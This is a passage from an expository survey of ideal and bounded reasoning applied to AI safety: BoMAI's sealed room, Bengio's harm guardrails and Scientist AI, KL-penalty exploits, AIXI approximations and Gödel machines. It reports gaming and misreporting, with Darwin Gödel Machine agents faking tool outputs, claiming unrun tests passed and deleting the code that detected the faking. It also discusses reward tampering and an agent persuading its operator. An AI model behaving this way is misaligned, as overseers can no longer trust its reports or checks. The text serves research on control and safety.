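The reply is less convincing for beliefs that a system reaches by reasoning. NARS can reach conflicting answers by different routes, which leaves it open to Dutch-book bets, but so can a Bayesian program that has to stop early. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that probabilities calculated with limited resources cannot be expected to follow the laws of probability, because following them also takes computation. This inconsistency is therefore no reason to prefer such a Bayesian program to NARS, although the Bayesian program at least has a target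 against which to measure its error.

NARS's behaviour is hard to predict from its design alone. Suppose two copies receive the same eight reports about swans, of which four say "white". One copy has time to consider only four reports, three of which say "white". The other has time for only four reports, one of which says "white". Their expectations are 0.7 and 0.3, so they may make opposite choices, yet both are rational by Wang's standard. An observer can check that each copy applied the rules correctly, but she needs a record of what it had considered to predict its answer. Wang raised the same difficulty about goals with Muehlhauser.

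### Bounded rationality as a test of correctness

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, proposes using Simon's idea of bounded rationality to decide whether an agent built on a large AI model works correctly. A developer can inspect an ordinary program's rules before using it, but can't inspect an agent's plan in advance because the agent makes the plan after it receives a goal. Foster would judge the agent's decisions by the information, time and resources it had when it made them, so a reasonable decision could be correct even if the agent did not achieve the goal.

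Foster considers several ways to define rationality precisely for limited agents. One is regret, which compares the agent's result with the best possible one. Another comes from Simon, who thought that limited agents look for a solution that is good enough and then stop. Foster also wants a safety envelope, a set of states that the agent must never leave. Suppose an agent has to book a flight for less than $450 and must never spend more than $500. It books one for $420, although another site that it had no time to check was selling a seat for $380. Its regret is $40, but it has met the $450 target and stayed inside the safety envelope.

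An observer who knew that the agent was correct in Simon's sense could predict that it would book a flight for less than $450, but not which one. To decide whether a failure was reasonable, she would also have to know what the agent had seen and how much time it had left. Foster lists the formal foundations of such a standard as work still to do.

The $500 limit is easier to guarantee. It may be impossible to prove that no plan the agent might invent would break the limit, so Foster recommends enforcing such limits with a separate, much simpler program, which here would refuse any payment above $500. Like Shannon's routine for legal chess moves, this program works whether or not the agent is rational, as long as every payment has to go through it.

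## Safety guarantees that assume Bayesian inference

Some researchers use ideal inference to prove that an agent will be safe. Their theorems predict that the agent won't do a certain kind of harm if it updates its beliefs as a Bayesian would and meets some further conditions.

### The agent in a sealed room

AIXI may have a reason to seize control of its own reward signal. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents a variant that learns not to. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its answers and types in observations and rewards. It works in episodes and tries to maximise only the rewards of the current one. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0.

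Suppose the agent persuades the operator to build it a more powerful computer. By the time he leaves the room, the agent has already received all the rewards it was trying to maximise, so it gains nothing from the plan. Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious if it has no reason to influence the outside world.

To learn safely, the agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose all the actions in an episode. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more from it. The chance falls towards zero over time, because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided its hypotheses include the true environment and the way the mentor actually acts.

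The sealed room works only if the agent also believes that outside events can't affect its rewards. Like the cleaning robot described earlier, the agent can't tell from experience whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. If it believes its reward is the stored number, it could try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory.

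Cohen and colleagues deal with this by choosing a special prior. Each hypothesis is a program with limited memory during an episode, when it calculates the rewards, and unlimited memory between episodes. For every extra bit of memory the program uses during an episode, the prior multiplies its weight by $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. If the rewards it calculates depend on what the operator does after he leaves, the program has to simulate those events before the episode ends, which ought to take more memory. If it needs 100 more bits than an otherwise equally probable program, its prior weight is about 38,000 times smaller when $\beta$ is 0.9, and about $10^{30}$ times smaller when $\beta$ is 0.5.

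The proof that the agent becomes unambitious has four steps:

1. The agent plans with its single most probable hypothesis. Eventually, this hypothesis predicts the results of the agent's own behaviour almost perfectly.
2. If $\beta$ is small enough, it is almost certain that from some point on this hypothesis uses no more memory than the true one.
3. By assumption, any hypothesis that is this accurate, but makes rewards depend on the agent's effects on the outside world, uses more memory than the true one.
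4. So from some point on, the agent plans with a hypothesis that gives it no reason to influence the outside world.

The evidence for the assumption in step 3 is thin. Cohen and colleagues identified the smallest neural network that beat the median on each of ten tasks from a public reinforcement learning leaderboard. These networks were mostly larger for tasks with more variables. The widest layer had 20 units for a car task with two variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two walking tasks with 24 variables each. But the people who built the networks had little reason to save memory, and the comparison is between different tasks, while the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing pairs of environments in which one contains the other, and don't claim to have settled the matter.

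The theorem also gives no bound on how long the agent takes to become unambitious. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument about the time before that. They expect the agent to learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Even an unambitious agent has a reason to give convincing answers rather than correct ones, since the operator rewards whatever convinces him.

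BoMAI's designers describe it as "wildly intractable", because it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The room would be much easier to build. It is a glass box inside two concrete ones, separated by near-vacuums, and they think a large company could afford it.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Another approach is to check each action that a possibly unsafe agent proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study a guardrail, a program that blocks an action if the risk of harm is too high. The risk depends on which theory of the world is true, and that is unknown.

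Their bound relies on the fact that evidence rarely makes a true theory look very improbable. Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair or that it lands heads 90% of the time. One divided by the probability of the true theory is 2 at the start. It rises to 2.8 after a head and falls to 1.2 after a tail. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average is still 2. Bengio and colleagues use the general result that this average never rises, whatever the theories are. One divided by the true theory's probability therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value, because otherwise its average would rise.

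The bound follows in four steps. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the true theory and $\delta$ the risk of failure that the designer accepts.

1. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta p$.
2. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the running total, meaning the sum of its own probability and those of all theories ranked above it.
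3. The running total is never more than 1. So if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta p$, the guardrail keeps the true theory whenever the condition in step 1 holds.
4. The highest risk of harm under any theory it keeps is then at least as high as the true risk.

If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, $H$ is harm, $x$ is the proposed action and its context, and $I^\alpha$ is the set of theories the guardrail keeps, the result is

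$$P(H\mid \tau^*,x)\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(H\mid\tau_i,x).$$

Suppose there are three theories, each with a prior of 1/3, and the designer accepts a $\delta$ of 10%. Then $\alpha$ has to be below 1/30, so she sets it to 0.03. After some observations, the theories stand as follows:

| Theory | Probability now | Probability divided by running total | Risk of harm from the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
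| A | 0.6 | 0.6/0.6 = 1 | 1% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 | 5% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1/1 = 0.1 | 40% |

All three theories have probabilities above 0.03, so the guardrail keeps them all and bounds the risk at 40%. A Bayesian who averaged over the theories would estimate the risk at 6.1%. If the limit is 10%, the guardrail blocks the action, although the average would allow it. If later evidence reduces the probability of C to 0.02, the guardrail drops C, the bound falls to 5%, and the action can go ahead. This could happen even if C is true, but the chance that it ever will is at most 10%.

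A simpler rule applies when observations are independent draws from a fixed process. The guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of probability and risk, which is C in the table ($0.1\times0.4=0.04$). With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, so another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm. But nobody knows how much data is enough, and an agent that is still learning does not get independent draws, because its choices affect what it sees.

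Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a game with 1,024 possible theories, few enough for a computer to do the Bayesian calculation exactly. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times, and too high a reward causes an explosion that kills it, so its goal conflicts with its safety. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died but got little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.0001, which makes the guardrail very cautious. If the true theory were a 100-bit program with a prior of $2^{-100}$, $\alpha$ would have to be below $10^{-31}$. The guardrail might then block almost any action, because at least one theory on its list would forbid it.

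The bound also covers only one action at a time. When a guardrail allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%, the agent often died, even if the guardrail used the true theory. If an agent takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

A theory about harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records, so more data from before then can't tell them apart. A cautious list helps because, if $\alpha$ is small enough, it will probably include both theories. The guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

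### The error that the bound leaves out

No computer could list every theory about the real world, and even approximate inference can be intractable. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortised inference, which means training a neural network in advance to estimate posterior probabilities quickly when the guardrail needs them.

This may sound circular, since nobody knows the correct posterior to train the network on. But it is often possible to compare two theories without adding up the weights of all the others. One way to train the network is this:

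1. The network gives a probability to each of two theories.
2. A separate program multiplies each theory's prior by the probability that the theory gives to the data. Suppose the results are 0.0006 and 0.0001.
3. The first theory should therefore be six times as probable as the second. If the network's ratio is different, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the gap.
4. The procedure repeats this for many other pairs.

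If the ratio were right for every pair, the network would have learned the exact posterior. In practice some error will remain, and the bound on harm doesn't allow for it. In the three-theory case, suppose the network gives C a probability of 0.02 when the correct value is 0.1. The guardrail drops C and reports a risk of at most 5%, when the true risk may be 40%. The designer's 10% allowance covers only the chance that the data will mislead a perfect reasoner, so it doesn't account for the network's error.

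Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also worry that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Errors that are rare among ordinary actions could then be common among the actions the agent proposes.

### Scientist AI

In February 2025, Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a system built around a network that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the system's safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from LawZero, the non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded. They call the network the Predictor.

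An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, and Bengio and colleagues think it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation as a result. The Predictor's training data therefore separate what people say from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company claiming that its product is safe. The data record that the company made the claim, and the Predictor has to infer from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

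Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed set of data. No part of the training may reward it for the effects of its answers, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. The Predictor can forecast that a warning about a bank will make customers withdraw their money, but training never rewards it for causing or preventing a run on the bank. Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, controls which answers the system releases. It can use the Predictor as a guardrail and withhold an answer if the predicted risk is too high.

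The 2024 bound left out the errors of a trained network. The 2026 paper deals with them by arguing that training is unlikely to produce dangerous ones. It groups all possible Predictors by their training error and uses two quantities. $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. $C$ is the most by which training can multiply this fraction within a group. Whichever group the trained Predictor ends up in, its chance of being dangerous is at most $C$ times $R$, so

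$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R.$$

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because they consider only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. For example, suppose a plot succeeds only if the guardrail underestimates the danger on 40 separate occasions. If a random Predictor had an independent 50% chance of doing so each time, $R$ would be $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. Even if training multiplied this by a thousand, the bound would be about one in a billion.

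But the errors of a real network may not be independent. If it wrongly rates a certain chemical as harmless, that error alone could make it approve all 40 steps. The bound would still be correct, but $R$ might be far larger. It is also hard to know how much training might raise the fraction. Consequence-invariance removes any direct reward for dangerous behaviour, but dangerous Predictors might share some feature that training favours for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but do not measure either in a trained network.

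Even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe only according to the posterior's estimate of harm, which may miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. The posterior also averages over theories, so in the three-theory case a perfect Predictor would report a risk of 6.1% rather than the cautious bound of 40%. Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not cover, among other things, misuse, queries designed to fool the Predictor, or the safety of agents built on top of it. They also do not provide a finished method for separating claims from facts in the data. *AI Safety* likewise treats the Predictor as one component that needs independent checks and operational controls.

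Sometimes the posterior doesn't determine which forecast the system should publish. Suppose customers leave their money in a bank if its published chance of failure is below 50%, and the bank then has a 5% chance of failing. Otherwise, they withdraw it and the chance rises to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be correct. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the Scaffold makes this choice. Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to follow explicit rules that people can audit, so an observer has to read those rules to predict the published forecast.

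### When a Bayesian imitator fails to constrain an agent

Bayesian inference can also make a safety measure weaker. Developers who train language models with rewards usually add a penalty for straying too far from a base model that imitates human text. The penalty is meant to stop the model from earning rewards in ways no person would approve of. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) examine what happens if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of a trusted person.

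KL divergence is the usual measure of how far an agent's behaviour is from the base model's. It is roughly the average strength of the evidence, from the agent's actions, that the agent rather than the base model chose them. An agent that always takes an action the base model would take with probability 1 in 1,000 uses about 10 bits of its allowed divergence.

An agent that stays close to an imitator can still be far from the person being imitated. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the imitator has too little data to rule this out and gives it a 1% chance. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time is at distance zero from the imitator and at an infinite distance from the person.

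The main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this uncertainty. Let $U$ be its utility function and $E$ some event that has never happened before. Once $E$ happens, then for any value $v$ below the highest the agent could expect, there is a policy $\pi$ worth more than $v$ whose distance from the imitator $\xi$, in bits, satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(x)).$$

Here $K$ is again the length of the shortest program, $d$ is a small constant, and $\xi(x)$ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The right-hand side is small if the utility function and the event are simple and $v$ is chosen to keep the last term small. A sum of rewards is a very simple utility function.

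To see why, suppose $E$ is snow in July, in a place where that has never happened. Every hypothesis about how the person behaves has a variant in which he behaves the same way until it snows in July, and then does whatever earns the agent the most reward. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original's weight. The two make the same predictions until it snows in July, so observing him before then doesn't change this ratio. When the snow comes, the imitator must therefore give the reward-maximising behaviour at least about a one in a million chance. The agent can then adopt this behaviour for a single penalty of about 20 bits, however long it continues.

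Training the imitator on more data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit, so the allowance a designer can safely give the agent hardly rises.

They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as both the student and the base model. The agent earned rewards when the student's replies sounded positive, and it had a fixed allowance of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation. With the larger allowance, the agent used much of it near the start to switch to saying nothing, and staying silent then used almost no more of it. The student said nothing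 either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

An allowance of 10 nats lets an agent always do something the base model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations are persistently silent even that often. When they asked another language model to compare transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher over the agent's about 85% of the time with the smaller allowance and 89% with the larger. Silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same allowance.

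The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian reasoner. The theorem also relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. But the agent redirected a good imitator into simple, unhelpful behaviour for a small penalty, most of which it incurred only once, as the proof would suggest.

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose uses the same kind of list as the cautious guardrail. The imitator keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

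| Model of the person | Press the button | Wait | Write a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cautious imitator | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The bottom row adds up to only 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help. If the true model is on the list, the cautious imitator never makes an action more probable than the person does. An agent within a given distance of this imitator is therefore at least as close to the person. If C is true, the agent can never press the button, whereas an imitator that averaged over the models would have left the agent some chance of pressing it.

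The agent needs less help over time, though it may always need some. The restriction may also prevent it from achieving some things a superhuman planner could. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the remedy, because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently. Training several networks and using the lowest probability they assign might be a step towards it, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

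## Experiments with programs built to approximate an ideal

Nobody has yet run the cautious imitator. But since about 2010, researchers have run simplified versions of AIXI on small problems, where they could compare the program's behaviour with ideal behaviour.

### AIXI on a workstation

AIXI requires a sum over all programs and a plan that covers every possible future. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced both with methods that an ordinary workstation could run. The resulting agent is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW.

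In place of all programs, it uses context-tree weighting (CTW), an existing method for predicting sequences of bits. Each hypothesis is a tree that determines which of the most recent bits matter for the next one. A tree with no branches ignores the past, and a tree with one branching point looks only at the last bit. Each end point of a tree stands for one context. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed that context so far, the tree predicts a 1 with probability

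$$\frac{b+1/2}{a+b+1}.$$

Smaller trees have a higher prior weight, as shorter programs do in Solomonoff's prior. With a maximum depth of five bits there are 458,330 possible trees, but the program doesn't have to go through them one by one. It stores a single full tree and calculates a probability $P_n$ for the data at each node $n$, starting from the end points:

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

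$\mathrm{KT}_n$ is the probability of the data at node $n$ if earlier bits don't affect the prediction any further, and $P_{n0}P_{n1}$ is the probability if the next bit back does. The value at the root is exactly the Bayesian mixture over all the trees. At a depth of five, each new bit changes only six nodes.

The alternating sequence that defeated Laplace's rule is easy for this method, even with a depth of one. The program then has two hypotheses with equal weight: either the last bit matters or it doesn't. If the sequence starts with a 0 and continues 10101010, the tree that ignores the past gives those eight bits a probability of 0.0011. The tree that looks at the last bit gives them 0.075, which is 70 times as much. The mixture now predicts a 1 with a probability of 0.89. (By Putnam's argument, some other computable sequence must defeat this program too.)

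Veness and colleagues adapt CTW for an agent by including the agent's actions in the history but predicting only its percepts, with a separate tree for each bit of the percept.

The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. It repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Starting from the present, follow the actions that look most worth examining, and let the CTW model generate a percept after each one.
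2. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the search tree, add it.
3. Choose random actions from there to the horizon, and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Use the total to update the estimated value of every situation along the path.

An action is worth examining if its estimated value is high or the search has rarely tried it. If the search has tried an action $T_a$ times out of $T$, the action's score is its estimated value, scaled to lie between zero and one, plus $C\sqrt{\log T/T_a}$. With $C=1$, an action with an estimated value of 0.6 after 90 trials out of 100 scores 0.83, while one with an estimated value of 0.5 after 10 trials scores 1.18, so the search tries the second action next. With unlimited time, the estimates converge on the values an exhaustive search would give.

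### Scores against the best possible play

Veness and colleagues first let the agent learn each task with some random exploration, then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. They give the best possible average reward for Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, and readers can work it out from the rules for four other tasks.

| Task | Agent's average reward | Best possible |
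| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the goal in a row of four cells without seeing one's position | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Find one corner of a 4 × 4 grid without seeing one's position | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.056 |
| Choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger | 1.12 | 1.08 |

The agent beat the best possible expected average of 1.08 on the tiger task because it was lucky. Listening at the doors carries a penalty of 1 and is right 85% of the time, and opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100. Even an optimal agent opens the wrong door about 3% of the time, so its average over 5,000 cycles can easily differ from 1.08 by 0.14.

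Someone who knew the ideal could have predicted a surprising strategy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent's rock beats it, and then to play paper. The scissors rounds average zero, and a third of them are followed by a certain win, so one round in four is a certain win and the average score is 0.25 per round. Any other strategy scores less, so an agent that averages 0.25 must be playing this way nearly all the time.

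In the grid, the ideal doesn't determine the agent's actions. The agent can't see where it is, and it jumps to a random cell each time it reaches the corner. It needs up to three moves right and three moves down, and eight orders of these moves are equally good. An observer could predict the score but not the next move, especially because the search relies on random samples.

Veness and colleagues report near-optimal performance on three more tasks, including tic-tac-toe against a random opponent. The agent did at least as well as two rival learning programs on every task, although one of them could not run on tic-tac-toe. But it needed a lot of experience for such small problems, including five million cycles for Kuhn poker. In a harder version of the tiger task, each action took 12.6 seconds of search.

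The tasks were also a weak test of planning. A simpler planner, which sampled random futures after each possible action and built no tree, matched or nearly matched the full agent on six of the eight. At rock-paper-scissors it scored 0.20 instead of 0.25. The difference was large only in the harder tiger task, where the agent must listen while sitting down and then stand up before opening a door. The full agent scored 3.97 on that task and the simpler one scored −0.97.

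### Pac-Man with a short memory

The largest task was a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. The agent could see only nearby walls, ghosts in a direct line of sight, and rough signs of food. The game has about $10^{60}$ states, and nobody knows the best policy, so there is no ideal score to compare the agent with. Planning exhaustively four moves ahead would require considering about $5\times10^{21}$ sequences of actions and observations, even ignoring rewards. The agent used 500 simulations per move in its main training run.

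Its score improved with more experience and with more search. It learned not to run into walls, to look for food and to run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, even though the pill made them harmless. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

The program's limits may explain the erratic behaviour. Each cycle of the game takes 26 bits to record, and the trees used only the last 96 bits, so the agent's predictions depended on less than four cycles of history. It also planned only four moves ahead. In a long corridor, it could therefore have no record of which end it had come from and find no reward in either direction. An observer who knew the depth of the trees and the planning horizon might have predicted this, but one who knew only that the agent approximated AIXI would not have, since AIXI uses its entire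 history.

### Which guarantees survive

Some of AIXI's guarantees still hold if the environment is simple enough. Veness and colleagues consider environments in which the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, and always in the same way. If the trees are deep enough, the total squared error of the predictions grows at most logarithmically with time, so the average error per cycle goes to zero. The agent's estimate of the reward any fixed policy will earn also becomes accurate on average.

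If the agent can also always recover from its mistakes, there is an argument that its average reward approaches the best possible. Veness and colleagues admit that this argument isn't completely rigorous, because the theorem covers a list of hypotheses and the trees have adjustable probabilities that no list can contain. The argument also requires the agent to plan further ahead as its lifetime grows, but in the experiments the planning horizon was fixed at between 2 and 12 cycles.

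This agent no longer has the guarantee for all computable environments. Suppose a light shows which of two doors is safe, and the agent then walks down a corridor so long that it receives more than 96 bits of identical percepts before it reaches the doors. AIXI could learn to use the light, but this agent can't, however often it makes the trip. The restriction makes the agent less capable but more predictable, because a designer can work out in advance some patterns it will never learn. She can also calculate its prior exactly.

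Some of MC-AIXI-CTW's behaviour comes from design choices that are not part of the ideal, AIXI. AIXI explores when the expected gain from new information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it. MC-AIXI-CTW can't calculate this more than a few steps ahead, so its designers had it act at random during training, almost all the time at first and less often later. They set the exploration rate, the horizon and the depth of the context trees separately for each task.

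### Later versions

The agents on Aslanides's AIXIjs website are all Bayesian, but they differ in their goals or in how they explore. As far as Aslanides knew, the AIXIjs experiments were the first to compare such agents in non-trivial settings.

Two of the agents seek knowledge instead of reward and differ only in how they measure it. The first gets more utility from percepts it thought improbable, and the second gets utility only when a percept changes its beliefs. Suppose each already knows everything about its world, which contains a room with a steady light and a room where a fair coin is tossed for ever. The first agent gets −1 per cycle from the light and −0.5 from the coin, so it always watches the coin. The second gets nothing from either room and has no reason to prefer one. To predict which room an agent will choose, an observer has to know its utility function as well as that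 it is an ideal Bayesian.

Another AIXIjs agent acts on the simplest hypothesis that the data have not ruled out. If that hypothesis gives a fair coin a 90% chance of landing heads, no sequence of tosses will rule it out, so the agent will keep using it. A Bayesian mixture would soon give the hypothesis almost no weight.

Veness and colleagues suggested replacing the most recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether the agent has eaten a power pill in the last 20 moves. Their algorithm would remain efficient, and the agent could remember useful facts for longer. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) continues this work with logical descriptions of the agent's situation. An observer would then have to know the available descriptions to tell what the agent can learn.

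### A universal agent without a model of the world

Most practical reinforcement learning programs learn directly how much reward to expect after each action, without predicting their surroundings. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that an ideal agent can work this way too. Its agent, AIQI, keeps a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses about its own future reward. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but it takes a random action at a small fixed rate.

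The agent can't check a prediction about future rewards until those rewards arrive, so if it looks 917 steps ahead, it has to wait 917 steps. Kim and Lee therefore insert the actual reward totals into its history only at widely spaced steps, so that each total is complete before the agent has to use it.

They prove that, with probability one, the agent eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best value available from its current position. AIXI has no such guarantee for margins below 1/4, and neither does any other agent that never acts at random. The cost can be high. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, and the designer wants a margin of 0.1 on a scale from zero to one, the conditions in the theorem require that:

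- the agent looks at least 917 steps ahead;
- it distinguishes at least 10,000 levels of reward;
- it acts at random no more than once in 10,000 steps.

The agent never stops taking random actions, so if one of two buttons would destroy the factory, it will almost certainly press that button eventually, even if it correctly predicts the result. Kim and Lee also do not say how long the agent will take to come within the margin.

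The theorem assumes a grain of truth, which here means that the agent's hypotheses include the correct one about its own rewards. Kim and Lee meet this assumption with the imaginary reflective oracle described earlier. No program can use such an oracle, so they ran their experiments with a computable approximation. Applying the theorem to a running program requires showing that the program's own hypotheses meet the assumption, so good scores in an experiment don't confirm the theorem.

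AIQI and AIXI can behave differently after the same history. Suppose both watch a player who often opens a door but always walks past the gold behind it. AIXI can learn from this where the gold is and take it. AIQI learns that opening the door has never led to a reward, so it may leave the door shut. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way when another policy produced its data, even where AIXI would eventually do as well as possible.

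### The Gödel machine

None of these agents can change its own program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the change is useful. This is close to the self-modification Yudkowsky asked for, with proofs at its core.

According to *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's short history of AI, the machine's original software contains axioms that describe its hardware, the software itself and whatever is known about the environment. The software also contains a utility function, which the user can choose freely, and a program that searches for proofs. While the machine works on its task, this program looks for new code and a proof that switching to it will raise expected utility. When it finds both, the machine switches, even if the new code deletes the search program.

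Schmidhuber's main theorem states that each rewrite is globally optimal. Before making a rewrite, the machine has to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, which could find something better later. Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 an hour. It finds a rewrite that would delete the searcher and raise its earnings to 1.2 an hour, for a total of 120. If the axioms imply that another ten hours of search will certainly produce a program that earns 1.4 an hour, waiting is worth $10+90\times1.4=136$. The machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better than waiting, so it doesn't switch.

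A Gödel machine's rewrites of itself are optimal only among improvements whose value the machine can prove. *Gödel Machines*, the paper that introduced the design, states this limit for speed-ups. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber adds that if no rewrite is provably useful, people won't find one either. That is true if people also have to prove a rewrite useful from the same axioms, but engineers usually rely on tests, and a change can be an improvement even if nobody can prove it in advance.

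An observer who accepts the axioms can predict that no rewrite will lower the machine's expected utility, however different its code becomes, so the small risks that worried Yudkowsky don't add up over a thousand rewrites. But she can't predict which rewrites the machine will make. The prediction can also fail if an axiom is false. For example, if the axioms say that a robot's main sensor never fails, the robot could correctly prove that it should switch off the spare to save power. And if the machine finds no proofs, it keeps running the program it started with.

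### Testing in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keep the idea of a program that rewrites itself but drop the requirement that it first prove each change beneficial. They consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding program built on one language model but hinder one built on another.

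Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed, and only the code around it changes. Each round works like this:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive. It prefers agents with high scores and few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. That agent's logs from earlier tests serve as the basis for a proposed new feature, which the agent then adds to its own code.
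3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agents were much better than the one the system started with. The improvement partly carried over to other language models and to tests not used in the selection.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
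| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench (repairing real Python software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

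These gains came from changes such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and having a model choose the best of several attempts. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed. In another version they kept only the latest agent, and a bad change made later improvements harder.

Tests can't guarantee that each change is an improvement. With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, luck alone often moves the score by three or four points, so the system can't reliably detect a change that adds two points. Picking the highest score also favours lucky agents. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% of the full set. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A Gödel machine would have had no proof that those changes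 were worth making, but the system's best result depended on them.

Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which an agent improved its score without solving the problem. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text instead of running the command. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had not run them. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. They had the code insert special markers whenever the agent actually used a tool, and they counted any markers in the model's own text as evidence of faking.

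One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, partly by removing false claims from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its lineage. Although its instructions said not to change the markers, it had removed the code that recorded them, so the check no longer found any fakes. The agents could not see the checking code during this run. Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more common when agents could see that code.

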